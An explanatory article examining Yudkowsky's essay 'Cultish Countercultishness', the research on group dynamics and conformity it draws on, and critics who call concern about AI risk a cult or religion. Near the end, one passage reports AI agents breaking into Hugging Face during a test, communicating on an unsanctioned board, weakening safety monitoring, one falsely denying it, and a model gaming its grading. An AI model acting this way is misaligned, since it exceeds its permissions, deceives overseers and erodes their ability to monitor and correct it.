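# Yudkowsky's "Cultish Countercultishness" and the charge that concern about AI risk is a cult

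## The 2007 essay and the ideas it builds on

*Cultish Countercultishness* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 December 2007. It discusses the question "This isn't a cult, is it?", which people ask members of unusual groups, usually nervously. Yudkowsky thinks this is a bad question. He grants that cults do terrible things to people, but denies that any hidden essence separates them from other groups. He thinks ordinary groups gradually become more cultish, and that a person who only wants to hear "no, it isn't" will stop watching for this. A later summary by readers, in *[SEQ RERUN] Cultish Countercultishness*, reduces the essay's advice to asking whether the group reasons soundly and whether it does awful things to its members.

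### Yudkowsky's position in 2007

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on how to make a future superhuman AI safe, and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Years later, he told Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that at parties he introduced himself as a decision theorist (someone who studies rules for choosing under uncertainty) or as MIRI's co-founder.

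Yudkowsky's other occupation was writing for the blog Overcoming Bias. The blogger nameandnature (2008), who was reading its archives at the time, describes it as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky as one of its main contributors. The blog's premise was that people who know the common patterns of human error might learn to work around them.

Yudkowsky had two causes, better reasoning and powerful AI. The second had an unhelpful name, Singularitarianism, which Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. In Yudkowsky's circle, it also implied working to make that event go well. The idea that a vastly powerful being would arrive soon and might end death or humanity sounded religious to listeners. Yudkowsky reports in the essay that people asked him whether his cause was a cult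 far more often when he talked about powerful AIs than when he talked about probability theory. He wrote that he did not know which carried the greater risk, but that powerful AI sounded weirder.

The accusation also came from inside his own audience. In a March 2009 follow-up, *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, Yudkowsky recalled that someone on a mailing list or blog he ran would occasionally start talking about cults and echo chambers. This frightened him because he could not tell whether his readers agreed with him for good reasons. The 2007 essay had already described both of his causes as at risk of becoming cultish, and added that giving people advice about how to think is dangerous in itself.

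### The posts on group failure

The essay closes a run of posts from December 2007 about how groups go wrong, and it leans on them heavily.

The first idea is the affective death spiral. It starts from the halo effect, in which people who see one good quality in a thing tend to see others too. Yudkowsky defines the spiral in *Death Spirals and the Cult Attractor* as a halo effect that reinforces itself. For example, a man buys a Mac and likes the screen, so he believes a friend who tells him that Macs never crash. He then likes the Mac more, and is readier to believe that Mac users are more creative than other people.

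Yudkowsky compares the loop to nuclear fission, in which each splitting atom can set off others. If each flattering claim a person accepts leads them to accept, on average, *k* more, then the first claim, whether or not it is true, produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … claims. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the admirer ends up believing that the thing will cure cancer.

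Students of cults had reported that groups often become more fanatical after a prediction fails or a scandal breaks. Yudkowsky (2007) took up this puzzle on 7 December in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. The standard explanation was cognitive dissonance. People who have given away their property because they expect a flying saucer cannot bear to admit the mistake, so they find reasons to believe more strongly.

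Yudkowsky proposed a second mechanism that does not require anyone to change their mind. Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Similarly, a group's average devotion rises when its doubters leave. If a choir's ten members have levels of devotion from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5. When the three least devoted resign after a quarrel, the average rises to 7, although no singer has become any keener. The remaining members' views may then shift too, because they now argue mostly with one another. Yudkowsky's own example in the evaporative cooling post is a transhumanist mailing list that moved to the left after a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them quit. He concluded that moderators should be slow to expel dissenters, since each expulsion makes someone else the oddball.

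Later research has discredited the best-known case behind that post. Yudkowsky took it from *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book in which Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a Chicago group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucer. Yudkowsky noted that one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. But Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed archives to show that the group recruited actively before the predicted date, and that afterwards its leader recanted and the group dissolved. The LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted that this finding should affect Yudkowsky's argument.

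When a group's doubters leave, the average conviction of those who remain rises, whatever happened in Chicago. The claim that groups often return stronger after a shock has weaker support. Kelly lists several later studies in which a failed prophecy weakened the group, including two on the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Yudkowsky cites as an example of a group that returned stronger. A group that loses its doubters may become more extreme, or it may shrink and die out.

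Yudkowsky published *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* on 12 December. In it he argues that a good central idea does not protect a group from becoming cultish. Its members are human, so they are prone to flattery, status games and contempt for outsiders, and the group decays by default, like food spoiling in a refrigerator after a power cut. Volunteers at a food bank can feed hungry people and still come to treat their founder as beyond criticism and sneer at the charity across town. Yudkowsky applied the point to his own side, arguing that a group built around rationality has to work against this decay like any other.

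"Lonely Dissent", from the end of the month, added the last idea, the discomfort of holding a view that nobody around you shares. A woman who tells her family at dinner that she has signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, will feel it at once. Her brother probably won't feel it when he says he is voting for one of the two main parties, even if he has thought about his decision less. Yudkowsky suspects that this fear of leaving the pack, which Solomon Asch's conformity experiments also provoked, prompts most nervous questions about cults.

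Together, these failures make up what Yudkowsky calls the cult attractor. An attractor is a state towards which a system drifts from many starting points, as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the river. At the food bank, praise for the founder's methods makes complaints look petty, and two sceptical volunteers leave. Those who stay hear less disagreement, so the next person with a doubt keeps quiet because she would have to voice it alone. Her silence leaves more room for praise. Each failure makes the others more likely, and a group can be only partway through this process.

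### What people mean by "cult"

Yudkowsky opens the essay with the popular sense of "cult", a group that controls and harms its members, and he takes it seriously. The real cults he describes shower recruits with affection during a personal crisis, deprive them of sleep, cut them off from their families and take their savings. He also mentions "serious brainwashing".

Sociologists of religion have been wary of the word "cult" for decades. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, traces much of its present force to Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder in November 1978. Nearly 300 of the dead were under seventeen. Journalists had tended to treat new religions one at a time, but after Jonestown they lumped them together as "cults", so that each group seemed to share the worst features of all the others.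 Yet Jones's organisation, the People's Temple, differed markedly from most of them, and the campaigners who warned the public about cults had not featured it in their literature before 1978.

Barker also describes a survey from January 1979 in which Albert Gollin asked residents of Washington, DC what they thought of various religious movements, including one that did not exist. One person in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter viewed it unfavourably. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that people often call a group a cult because it seems strange, since these respondents had no conduct to judge.

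Many scholars therefore use the term "new religious movement" instead, which leaves open whether a group does any harm. That term suits a commune better than a political circle or a company. "High-demand group" is a more neutral name for those, and it covers any group that asks for a lot of its members' time, money, loyalty or private life.

The dispute over brainwashing is about whether new religious movements took away their members' power to choose. In the 1970s some families who believed this paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced their new faith. Most of the expert support for the brainwashing theory came from psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it, though some in each field disagreed with their colleagues. Barker observes that the theory's defenders seldom studied current members and relied on former ones,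 especially those who had been deprogrammed. Deprogrammed members gave much harsher accounts than people who had left voluntarily.

Her own evidence came from the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, and she published it as *The making of a moonie* (1984). She obtained independent funding and a list of the British members, interviewed a random sample of them for at least eight hours each, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. She restates the result in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011): 90 per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did had left voluntarily within two years. By 1981 fewer than 4 per cent of those who had attended were still members. An American study of 104 potential converts produced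 very similar figures.

These numbers rule out the kind of technique deprogrammers described to parents, one that works on everyone and cannot be undone, but they do not rule out pressure. Barker herself thought both total control and wholly free choice unlikely. Four per cent is also not a small share, given that the workshop was recruiting people to a life of arranged marriage and long hours selling flowers in the street. Nor do the figures show how the movement affected the people who stayed. Sociologists would agree with Yudkowsky that "cult" does not pick out a natural kind, but most of them would reject his remark about brainwashing.

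### The community and the book

Yudkowsky wrote the blog posts known as the Sequences from 2006 to 2009. In 2009 he moved to a new forum, LessWrong, and a community of readers formed around it, with meetups, shared houses and eventually institutions. One participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* suspects that the comparison with religion helped create this community. In this account, listeners kept hearing talk of the singularity as a new faith, so Yudkowsky had to teach a way of thinking first, and a subculture grew out of that teaching. According to Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Yudkowsky himself stayed out of community-building from the first rationalist group house onwards.

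In 2015 MIRI released 333 of the essays as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Its publishers offered it as an introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality (which runs workshops on reasoning) and much of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time.

The rationalist community and the people who fear an AI catastrophe are overlapping groups. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* refers to how much history the effective altruism, rationality and AI safety communities share, and people working on AI risk in the early years had very likely read Yudkowsky. But the worry is older than the Sequences. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried after decades of building neural networks. Conversely, many people read LessWrong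 for the probability theory and doubt that AI will kill anyone. Neither group has a membership list, so the size of the overlap is a guess, but findings about life in a rationalist group house are not evidence about people like Hinton.

The essay exists in more than one version. The 2015 ebook keeps the vocabulary of the original post, including "Singularitarianism". MIRI said in *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (2018) that a later, revised edition put new readers ahead of strict fidelity to the blog. LessWrong now carries the revised wording.

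Most of the edits are cosmetic, but three affect the argument. Yudkowsky originally wrote of people who are cautious around Singularitarianism and worry that it will become a cult. In the revision, they are cautious around "ideas like intelligence explosion and superintelligent AI". This turns an admission about his own movement into a statement about ideas, which fits poorly with his claim elsewhere in the essay that cultishness belongs to groups more than to hypotheses. The revision also drops a short paragraph in which he complained that any answer to the cult question made him feel defensive, and joked, perhaps unwisely in an essay on cults, that it was not the job of a "Bayesian Master" to give reassurance. (Bayesian reasoning means adjusting the strength of one's beliefs to the evidence by the rules of probability.)

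The third edit moves a passage about harm from the body of the essay to a footnote. In it, Yudkowsky says he sees no legitimate reason for sleep deprivation or for threatening dissenters with beatings, and that people shouldn't join a group that does such things, whatever anyone calls it.

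## The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky numbers the faults he finds in the question "This isn't a cult, is it?". As premises, they run as follows.

1. Cultishness comes in degrees and its traits do not all arrive together, so one trait does not settle whether a group has the others. Nor do a group's faults make its central idea false.
2. People who seek reassurance stop inquiring once they get it, and stop resisting the habits that make any group more cultish.
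3. The nervousness behind the question follows how odd a group seems, more than how badly it reasons or how much harm it does.
4. Real cults use the same fear of disapproval to win and keep members.
5. Calm caution about what a group may turn into is sensible.
6. Any answer a member gives sounds like a defence.

He concludes that people should look at how the group reasons and decide for themselves whether they want to be part of it. The conclusion does not need all six premises. For example, even if the nervousness were a sound fear of harm, a "yes" or "no" would still be a poor way to learn whether a group harms anyone.

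### What one trait tells you about the next

In *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky argues that groups don't divide into cults and non-cults as cleanly as animals divide into dogs and cats. An animal born with dog DNA has the whole set of dog features, and no cat is partly a dog. When categories are this distinct, they support reliable inferences. Someone who sees that Socrates has ten fingers and speaks Greek can class him as human and infer that hemlock will kill him. Cult checklists, however, include items that also fit political parties and companies, such as encouraging members to distrust outside criticism. Yudkowsky observes that in online arguments, the accuser finds one item that applies and declares the group a cult, while the defender finds one that doesn't and declares it innocent.

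Yudkowsky writes that if a group adores its favourite idea and looks down on outsiders, you cannot deduce whether its members have stopped criticising the idea, or whether they will deprive you of sleep. That is true, because deduction requires certainty. But his own picture of a cult attractor supports a weaker inference. If group failures reinforce one another, they should occur together more often than by chance, so someone who sees two of them should think a third more likely.

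An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Imagine 1,000 groups. A visitor can easily see whether members treat the founder as beyond criticism and whether they dismiss outside critics as malicious, but not whether they shun people who leave.

| Visible traits the group has | Groups | Groups that shun leavers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| One | 200 | 32 | 16% |
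| Both | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All groups | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Before she looks, the odds that a group shuns leavers are 1 to 9. Both visible traits occur in 40 of the 100 groups that shun leavers and in 60 of the 900 that don't, so the combination is six times as common among the shunning groups. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 per cent. That is four times the initial 10 per cent, but still less than an even chance. The accuser who stops at one trait is wrong 84 per cent of the time in this example. The defender is wrong less often, but 28 groups with neither visible trait still shun their leavers.

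If the traits were unrelated, every row would show 10 per cent, and Yudkowsky's advice to consider each characteristic individually would be complete. But he thinks they are related, so a person who finds two bad signs should also look for a third.

Yudkowsky could accept this without giving up the premise. People can often observe a group's traits directly instead of estimating them. Once the visitor has learned from several former members how the group treated them, she can infer little more about shunning from the founder's reputation. Also, nobody has counted how often these traits occur together. The link between poor reasoning and physical cruelty may be weak, since political parties often reason poorly but seldom deprive their members of food.

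The second half of the premise separates an idea from the people who hold it. Yudkowsky's example is quantum physics, which is no less sound because many New Age followers invoke it. He adds that stupid ideas can have stupid followers too, so having such followers doesn't vindicate an idea either. If 200 people swear that a herb cures migraine, and we then learn that their leader expels doubters, their testimonials lose most of their value. The case for the herb is then as strong as it was before anyone testified, and a trial could still show that it works. An outsider who can't run the trial and has only the group's word will find it harder to judge whether the herb works.

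### Reassurance and doubt

Yudkowsky objects that reassurance leads people to check the wrong thing and then stop. A nervous member reads that cults use sleep deprivation, notices that her own group lets everyone sleep, and relaxes. She has ruled out only one item on a list, but because she now believes the group lacks some cult essence, she stops working against the ordinary slide into flattery and contempt for outsiders. Yudkowsky thinks nervousness also distorts what she sees before she is reassured. She is reluctant to notice any sign of cultishness because it would mean that she is in a cult.

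He offers no evidence for this, and people do not always behave this way. Fear can lead people to investigate as well as to stop investigating. A man who finds a lump may see a doctor because he is frightened, and may reasonably stop worrying when the biopsy comes back clear. Someone who nervously asks a member about cults may also learn from how the member replies. A member who laughs and lists the group's most cultish habits makes a better impression than one who takes offence.

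But the biopsy tests for the thing the man fears, and a tumour is either there or not, whereas a harmless group can become much less so within a year. No single check of a group could therefore justify lasting relief. The premise works better as a warning against treating the matter as closed than as a claim about how nervous people think.

Yudkowsky thinks a doubt should lead to an investigation that either confirms or removes it, and that a doubt that merely persists accomplishes nothing. Some doubts take a long time to resolve, though, and a person who can't tell whether a group is a cult has to choose under uncertainty, as decision theory describes. She might attend the public lectures, which take an evening, but decline to sign over her savings, because she could not get them back.

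### What the nervousness is about

Yudkowsky argues for the third premise by elimination. If people feared errors of reasoning, they would be as nervous at a Republican or Democratic rally, where hostility to outsiders is easy to find. If they feared physical harm, they would not worry about cryonics, since cryonicists are not known for depriving people of sleep. He suspects that they fear lonely dissent instead.

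The elimination leaves out at least one candidate, a new group's lack of a track record. Millions of people have attended party rallies and gone home afterwards, so a newcomer knows roughly what to expect. She knows much less about a commune that opened last year, so it is reasonable to be warier of it even if its beliefs are ordinary. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, writing that common wisdom contains a fair amount of actual wisdom and that it makes sense to demand an extra burden of proof for weirdness. But he replies that people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult sound as if they are worried about what their friends will think rather than weighing a burden of proof.

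He points to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments to show the force of that worry. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes seating one student among six to eight others for what Asch called a test of visual judgment. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The others were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People normally misjudge such lines less than 1 per cent of the time, but on those trials the 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never did. Some people still yielded when the lines differed by as much as seven inches.

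The pressure on Asch's subjects came from being alone in a disagreement, not from bullying. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch explained that he had told the majority not to argue with the subject, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, recruiting 210 people and analysing the results of 202. Five confederates gave wrong answers in six of the ten line tasks. One group of subjects answered wrongly in 33 per cent of those six tasks. A second group, which earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, did so in 25 per cent. Franzen and Mader cite an earlier review of 44 close replications, which also found an average of 25 per cent.

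They then asked about politics. When the confederates all said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of subjects agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates all said they should not. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Nobody answered these questions alone, so the gap is between groups pressured in opposite directions, and each pressure may have moved people by only about half as much. The subjects were students among strangers, answering mild questions they had perhaps seldom considered.

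These experiments make it credible that people will go to some lengths to avoid standing alone. They are weaker evidence about fear of cults, because no one in them was deciding whether to join anything. The subjects also conformed for different reasons. Some told Asch that they had decided the others were right, some that they did not want to spoil his results, and some that they took their disagreement as a sign of a defect they had to hide. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished conforming to other people's expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule, from treating their judgments as information. Only the first resembles the fear of lonely dissent, since a person who thinks "my friends find this group alarming, and they may know something" is using those friends' judgment as evidence.

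A researcher could test the third premise directly by describing invented groups that vary separately in oddness and cruelty, and asking people how nervous they would be about joining each one. The Washington survey comes closest. It found that people disliked a movement that did not exist, but it did not establish why. Without a direct test, the premise is a plausible guess about some of the people who ask the question.

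### The same fear inside the group

Asch's work better supports the fourth premise, that cults exploit the fear of disapproval by surrounding converts with agreement. Asch found that three opponents swayed subjects nearly as much as a larger group did. But when a single truthful partner broke the unanimity, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. If the partner joined the majority halfway through, errors rose about as high as if he had never been there, but some of his influence lasted if he left for an appointment instead.

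A recruit's sceptical sister is a partner in this sense. If the group persuades him to stop phoning her, he loses the person who most helps him hold on to his doubts. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that conformity keeps people where they are, whether inside or outside a flying-saucer cult.

But most people are outsiders, so the fear may well protect more people than it traps. Yudkowsky admits that it has "no doubt warned many potential victims away". Pressure from a unanimous group also has limits. In Barker's study, nine in ten people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops did not join. These points don't refute the premise, which is about how far anyone can trust the feeling. A man who joins during a divorce and makes all his new friends in the group will feel the same discomfort at the thought of leaving that he once felt at the thought of joining. The discomfort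 reflects what his friends at the time think, and they may be wrong in either case.

### Caution and the answer a member can give

Although Yudkowsky criticises nervousness, he shares the concern of cautious people who fear that his own movement will become a cult. One risk he names is that admirers will treat a future AI as a "Super Happy Agent" and accept any nice claim about it. He compares his essays on group failure to stones placed early in a game of Go to block a later move.

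Welcoming calm critics and finding nervous ones irritating is convenient for a founder, and a frightened person may have noticed something real. Yudkowsky does distinguish caution from nervousness without relying on tone. The cautious people he has in mind are equally careful around political parties and mainstream religions. Someone who examines a rationalist charity's accounts but never her church's is probably reacting to the charity's strangeness. Yudkowsky says less about what caution involves. His own precaution is mostly to write more essays, and he doesn't specify what event should make a member leave or which outsider should do the checking.

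His sixth complaint is that he cannot answer the question well. An "Evil Guru", he writes, would give an elaborate argument that this is not a cult, and the nervous person would gladly accept it. The readers' summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Cultish Countercultishness* gives the simpler explanation that a real cult member would not admit to being one. If harmful and harmless groups are equally likely to answer "no", hearing "no" does not change the odds that the group is harmful.

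This applies to bare denials and clever arguments, which are easy to give. Other answers are harder to fake. A member can hand over the group's accounts, name five people who left and let the questioner call them. A group that punishes leavers would find this difficult, so the offer is evidence. Yudkowsky's complaint therefore holds against asking whether a group is a cult, but much less against asking for details like these. He also recognises that an essay about avoiding cultishness may itself work as reassurance. In a joking seventh complaint, he adds that the whole explanation takes too long, and that anyone who tries it in conversation will hear "Aha, so you're admitting you're a cult!"

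### Three groups

For example, members of a political party may believe that their policies would cure nearly everything and that their critics are all dishonest. By Yudkowsky's standard these are failures of reasoning, and anyone who joins should watch for them in herself, even if nobody at the rally looks strange. But canvassing on Saturdays does her no harm, so she can join if she thinks the policies are good.

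People nervously ask whether a cryonics club is a cult much more often. Whether cryonics works depends on whether freezing preserves enough of a brain for some later technology to restore the person, not on how the club's members behave. Someone considering joining can judge the club by how members respond when asked about tissue damage at a meeting, and by whether they can cancel their contracts. If the answers are straight, the oddness of the idea is a reason to want good evidence before paying, but not a reason to avoid the meetings.

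Suppose a company runs a time-management course that keeps students awake for three nights and threatens anyone who dozes off. Yudkowsky flatly rejects sleep deprivation, so by his standard a prospective student should not enrol. This holds even though the teaching is ordinary and perhaps correct, and few people would call time management a cult. She can decide without defining a cult or judging whether the course's advice is true.

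She still has to decide what counts as depriving people of sleep. Startup founders often sleep very little too, and critics had raised that comparison with the investor Paul Graham.

### Admiration and disagreement for show

Graham wrote popular essays and ran Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and Y Combinator, a fund that invested in very young companies. In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, Yudkowsky says he found people accusing Graham of leading a cult in the same tone they used about Yudkowsky himself. They compared the long hours worked by the founders Y Combinator funded to sleep deprivation, and compared asking those founders to move to the San Francisco Bay Area to separating recruits from their families.

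Yudkowsky found the accusation against Graham absurd. Graham was rich, did not ask readers for donations, and was not building an AI or trying to save the world. Since Graham was accused without having these risk factors, Yudkowsky thought they might not explain the accusations against himself either. He began to suspect that people were uncomfortable with strong admiration. He called Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the most awesome book he had ever read, and said he knew people who would never allow themselves such a sentence for fear of having joined a cult.

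One apparently harmless group does not show that the label "cult" is uninformative. Finding out what the label indicates would require a survey of many groups, with and without it. A commenter on the 2009 post raised a more personal difficulty. He agreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything, and most people who agree with everything a charismatic leader says are followers. He believed that he had reached his opinions independently, but followers believe that too. He knew no way out "except the hard way", which presumably means checking the opinions one at a time.

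Yudkowsky thought the most cultish behaviour on Hacker News was people showing off how willing they were to disagree with Graham. He compares it to a library where other visitors make a show of choosing different shelves from yours, and gasp when a teenager borrows a book because you recommended it. Someone who rejects a book because Graham praised it is letting Graham's opinion decide what he reads, just as much as someone who buys it for that reason. The habit affected Yudkowsky too. When he voted down one of Graham's comments for being wrong, he could not help noticing that Graham had written it.

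Showy disagreement may still help the people watching. In one version of the line experiment, Asch planted a dissenter who always chose an even worse match than the majority did, and the subjects' errors still dropped to 9 per cent. A forum member who contradicts Graham only to look independent may likewise make it easier for someone with a real objection to voice it.

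## The charge that AI risk concern is a cult or religion, and the replies

Most of the people who asked Yudkowsky about cults in 2007 wanted reassurance. Critics have since called concern about AI risk a cult, but they mean different things by it. Some call the people who fear AI a cult and conclude that lawmakers should ignore them. Others distrust any persuasive argument that comes from strange people, or think that beliefs about AI risk copy apocalyptic religion. Since an attack on an AI executive's home in April 2026, some have also blamed those who predict doom for violence.

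### Andreessen's apocalypse cult

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, argues that AI risk concern has become a cult and that governments should not act on it, because the extreme beliefs of cults should not determine law. He means "cult" in the popular sense, since he mentions the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family and warns that some cults end in death. But his evidence is about what people believe, not how any group treats its members. He copies a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming total transformation of the world that a devoted few will survive or bring about, and inserts AI into it in brackets. In his version, the transformation is the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that could change its course are AI bans and airstrikes on data centres.

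The later parts of the definition of millenarianism fit AI risk concern less well. Millenarians expect a purified world that rewards believers. Andreessen equates the purified world with "AI bans", which would leave the world much as it is, and the reward with others admitting that the believers were right. People who think AI will kill everyone also expect it to kill them. The expectation of a better world suits AI enthusiasts more, including Andreessen, who promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love" and calls developing AI a moral obligation.

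Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor, annotated Andreessen's essay. Andreessen had said he would consider his opponents' arguments on their merits, and Jacobs objects that shouting about cults does not answer whether AI will kill us all. Jacobs sees no plausible way for that to happen. By judging the idea separately from its followers, he can accept something close to Andreessen's conclusion while rejecting this argument for it.

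Jacobs is a little unfair, because Andreessen does make an argument about AI. He writes that AI is mathematics and code, that it isn't alive, and that it won't develop goals any more than a toaster will. Whether this argument is good doesn't depend on whether the doomers are a cult. Its weak step is from "not alive" to "no goals". A chess program isn't alive either, but it reliably picks moves that lead to checkmate, and its opponent loses whether or not the program wants anything.

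Andreessen also calls the doomers' position unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his reasoning into premises and adds the complaint that doomers imagine an AI able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. That is a contradiction only if greater ability brings better aims, and brilliant fraudsters show that people can be very able and still have bad aims.

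The demand for a test is harder to answer, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. But the warning rests on smaller claims that people can test. One is that capable AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, will sometimes gain access or avoid oversight without permission because doing so helps them with their task. If agents had become far more capable and never done this, the claim would have failed.

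In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test calculated their scores. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. By contrast, Google reported the same month that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

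This supports the smaller claim and makes the toaster comparison hard to defend. It does not show that a stronger system would escape control permanently, or how likely extinction is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about agents doing office work. Andreessen's question about the danger zone still has no agreed answer.

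### Cegłowski's visitors in robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a subtler case in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb that October and published on his site Idle Words. He asks the audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and whose case seems airtight after an hour. Judged by its content (the inside view), the argument is convincing. But the visitors also live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests that they are a cult (the outside view). Cegłowski thinks the listener should trust the outside view.

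His reason is that being persuaded is poor evidence for people who are easily persuaded, including him. In his twenties, he would drive home through the Vermont forests listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracies, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Arguments about superintelligence give him the same feeling. He also has many objections to the arguments themselves, but thinks people should hesitate even if those objections fail. He calls the belief "Religion 2.0" because its followers imagine building a God instead of worshipping one, feel they must act at once, and need money.

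Matthew Graves replied to him in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Graves agrees that looking crankish is some evidence against an idea, but thinks this evidence loses most of its weight once a listener has heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. He also imagines Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder who developed high-yield wheat, predicting that he would save a billion lives. Almost everyone who says such a thing is wrong, so someone taking the outside view, which judges a claim by how similar claims have turned out, would have dismissed Borlaug along with the cranks.

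Graves assumes that the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one, but Cegłowski doubts that he himself can. An example with invented numbers shows how much this ability matters. Of 10,000 strange predictions of catastrophe, suppose 100 are true, and a true one convinces a listener 90 per cent of the time. If false ones convince him 30 per cent of the time, he will believe 90 true predictions and 2,970 false ones. A prediction that convinces him then has about a 3 per cent chance of being true, so Cegłowski's rule suits him. Graves's rule suits an expert whom false predictions fool only 1 per cent of the time, because the expert will believe 90 true ones and 99 false ones, which raises the chance to about 48 per cent.

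A 3 per cent chance of catastrophe is large, so even the first listener has no reason to forget the matter. He should take the argument to someone who is harder to fool. Cegłowski opens with a story about such a check. In 1945 someone asked whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and the physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation instead of laughing or panicking. As Cegłowski says, they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands advanced AI that well, so experts who examine the arguments still disagree.

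Graves thought the outside view already favoured his side, and he named ten researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, to show that concern about AI looked respectable. Cegłowski had suggested earlier that very clever people might be especially prone to "religious conversion about AI risk". If so, support from eminent people is not evidence that the concern is justified, and it is hard to see what pattern of support would be. Cegłowski's suggestion is about as difficult to falsify as the position Andreessen complains about.

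Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* praised Cegłowski's talk as recently as June 2026 and quoted his line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". In the talk, the sentence continues "given our current technology". He was describing 2016, when nobody could run a thousand capable agents in a test and watch what they did.

### The shape of a religion

Scholars of religion had noticed the resemblance earlier, first in people who looked forward to AI. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found in both an alienation from the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and a hope of living there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people copy their minds into machines and become immortal because the copies can multiply. Thelot (2026), in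 *The AI Apocalypse*, extends Geraci's apocalyptic reading to people who expect AI to end in disaster.

Geraci's analysis can be extended to some people concerned about AI risk. Yudkowsky wants to stop superhuman AI for now, but he has long hoped that technology will defeat death, so Geraci would recognise much of his outlook. But someone can think that a machine smarter than its makers would be hard to control without longing for a new world.

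The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extend the charge to seven futurist movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism (the project of overcoming the limits of body and mind through technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, from May 2026, Torres calls TESCREAL a secular religion that promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens". Torres, who was raised evangelical and left the faith, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", but later left transhumanism too. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, considers these ideas more influential than most of the world's religions.

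On this account, Andreessen and the people he calls a cult belong to the same faith. Torres describes the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, as a family dispute, and Epstein compares it to skirmishes between denominations. Nathalie Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult* (2026) applies the word "cult" mainly to the enthusiasts. It describes billionaires who believe that a superhuman intelligence will solve all of humanity's problems and who would replace democracy with their own rule. By "cult" she means an ideology that powerful people hold, not a group that controls its members.

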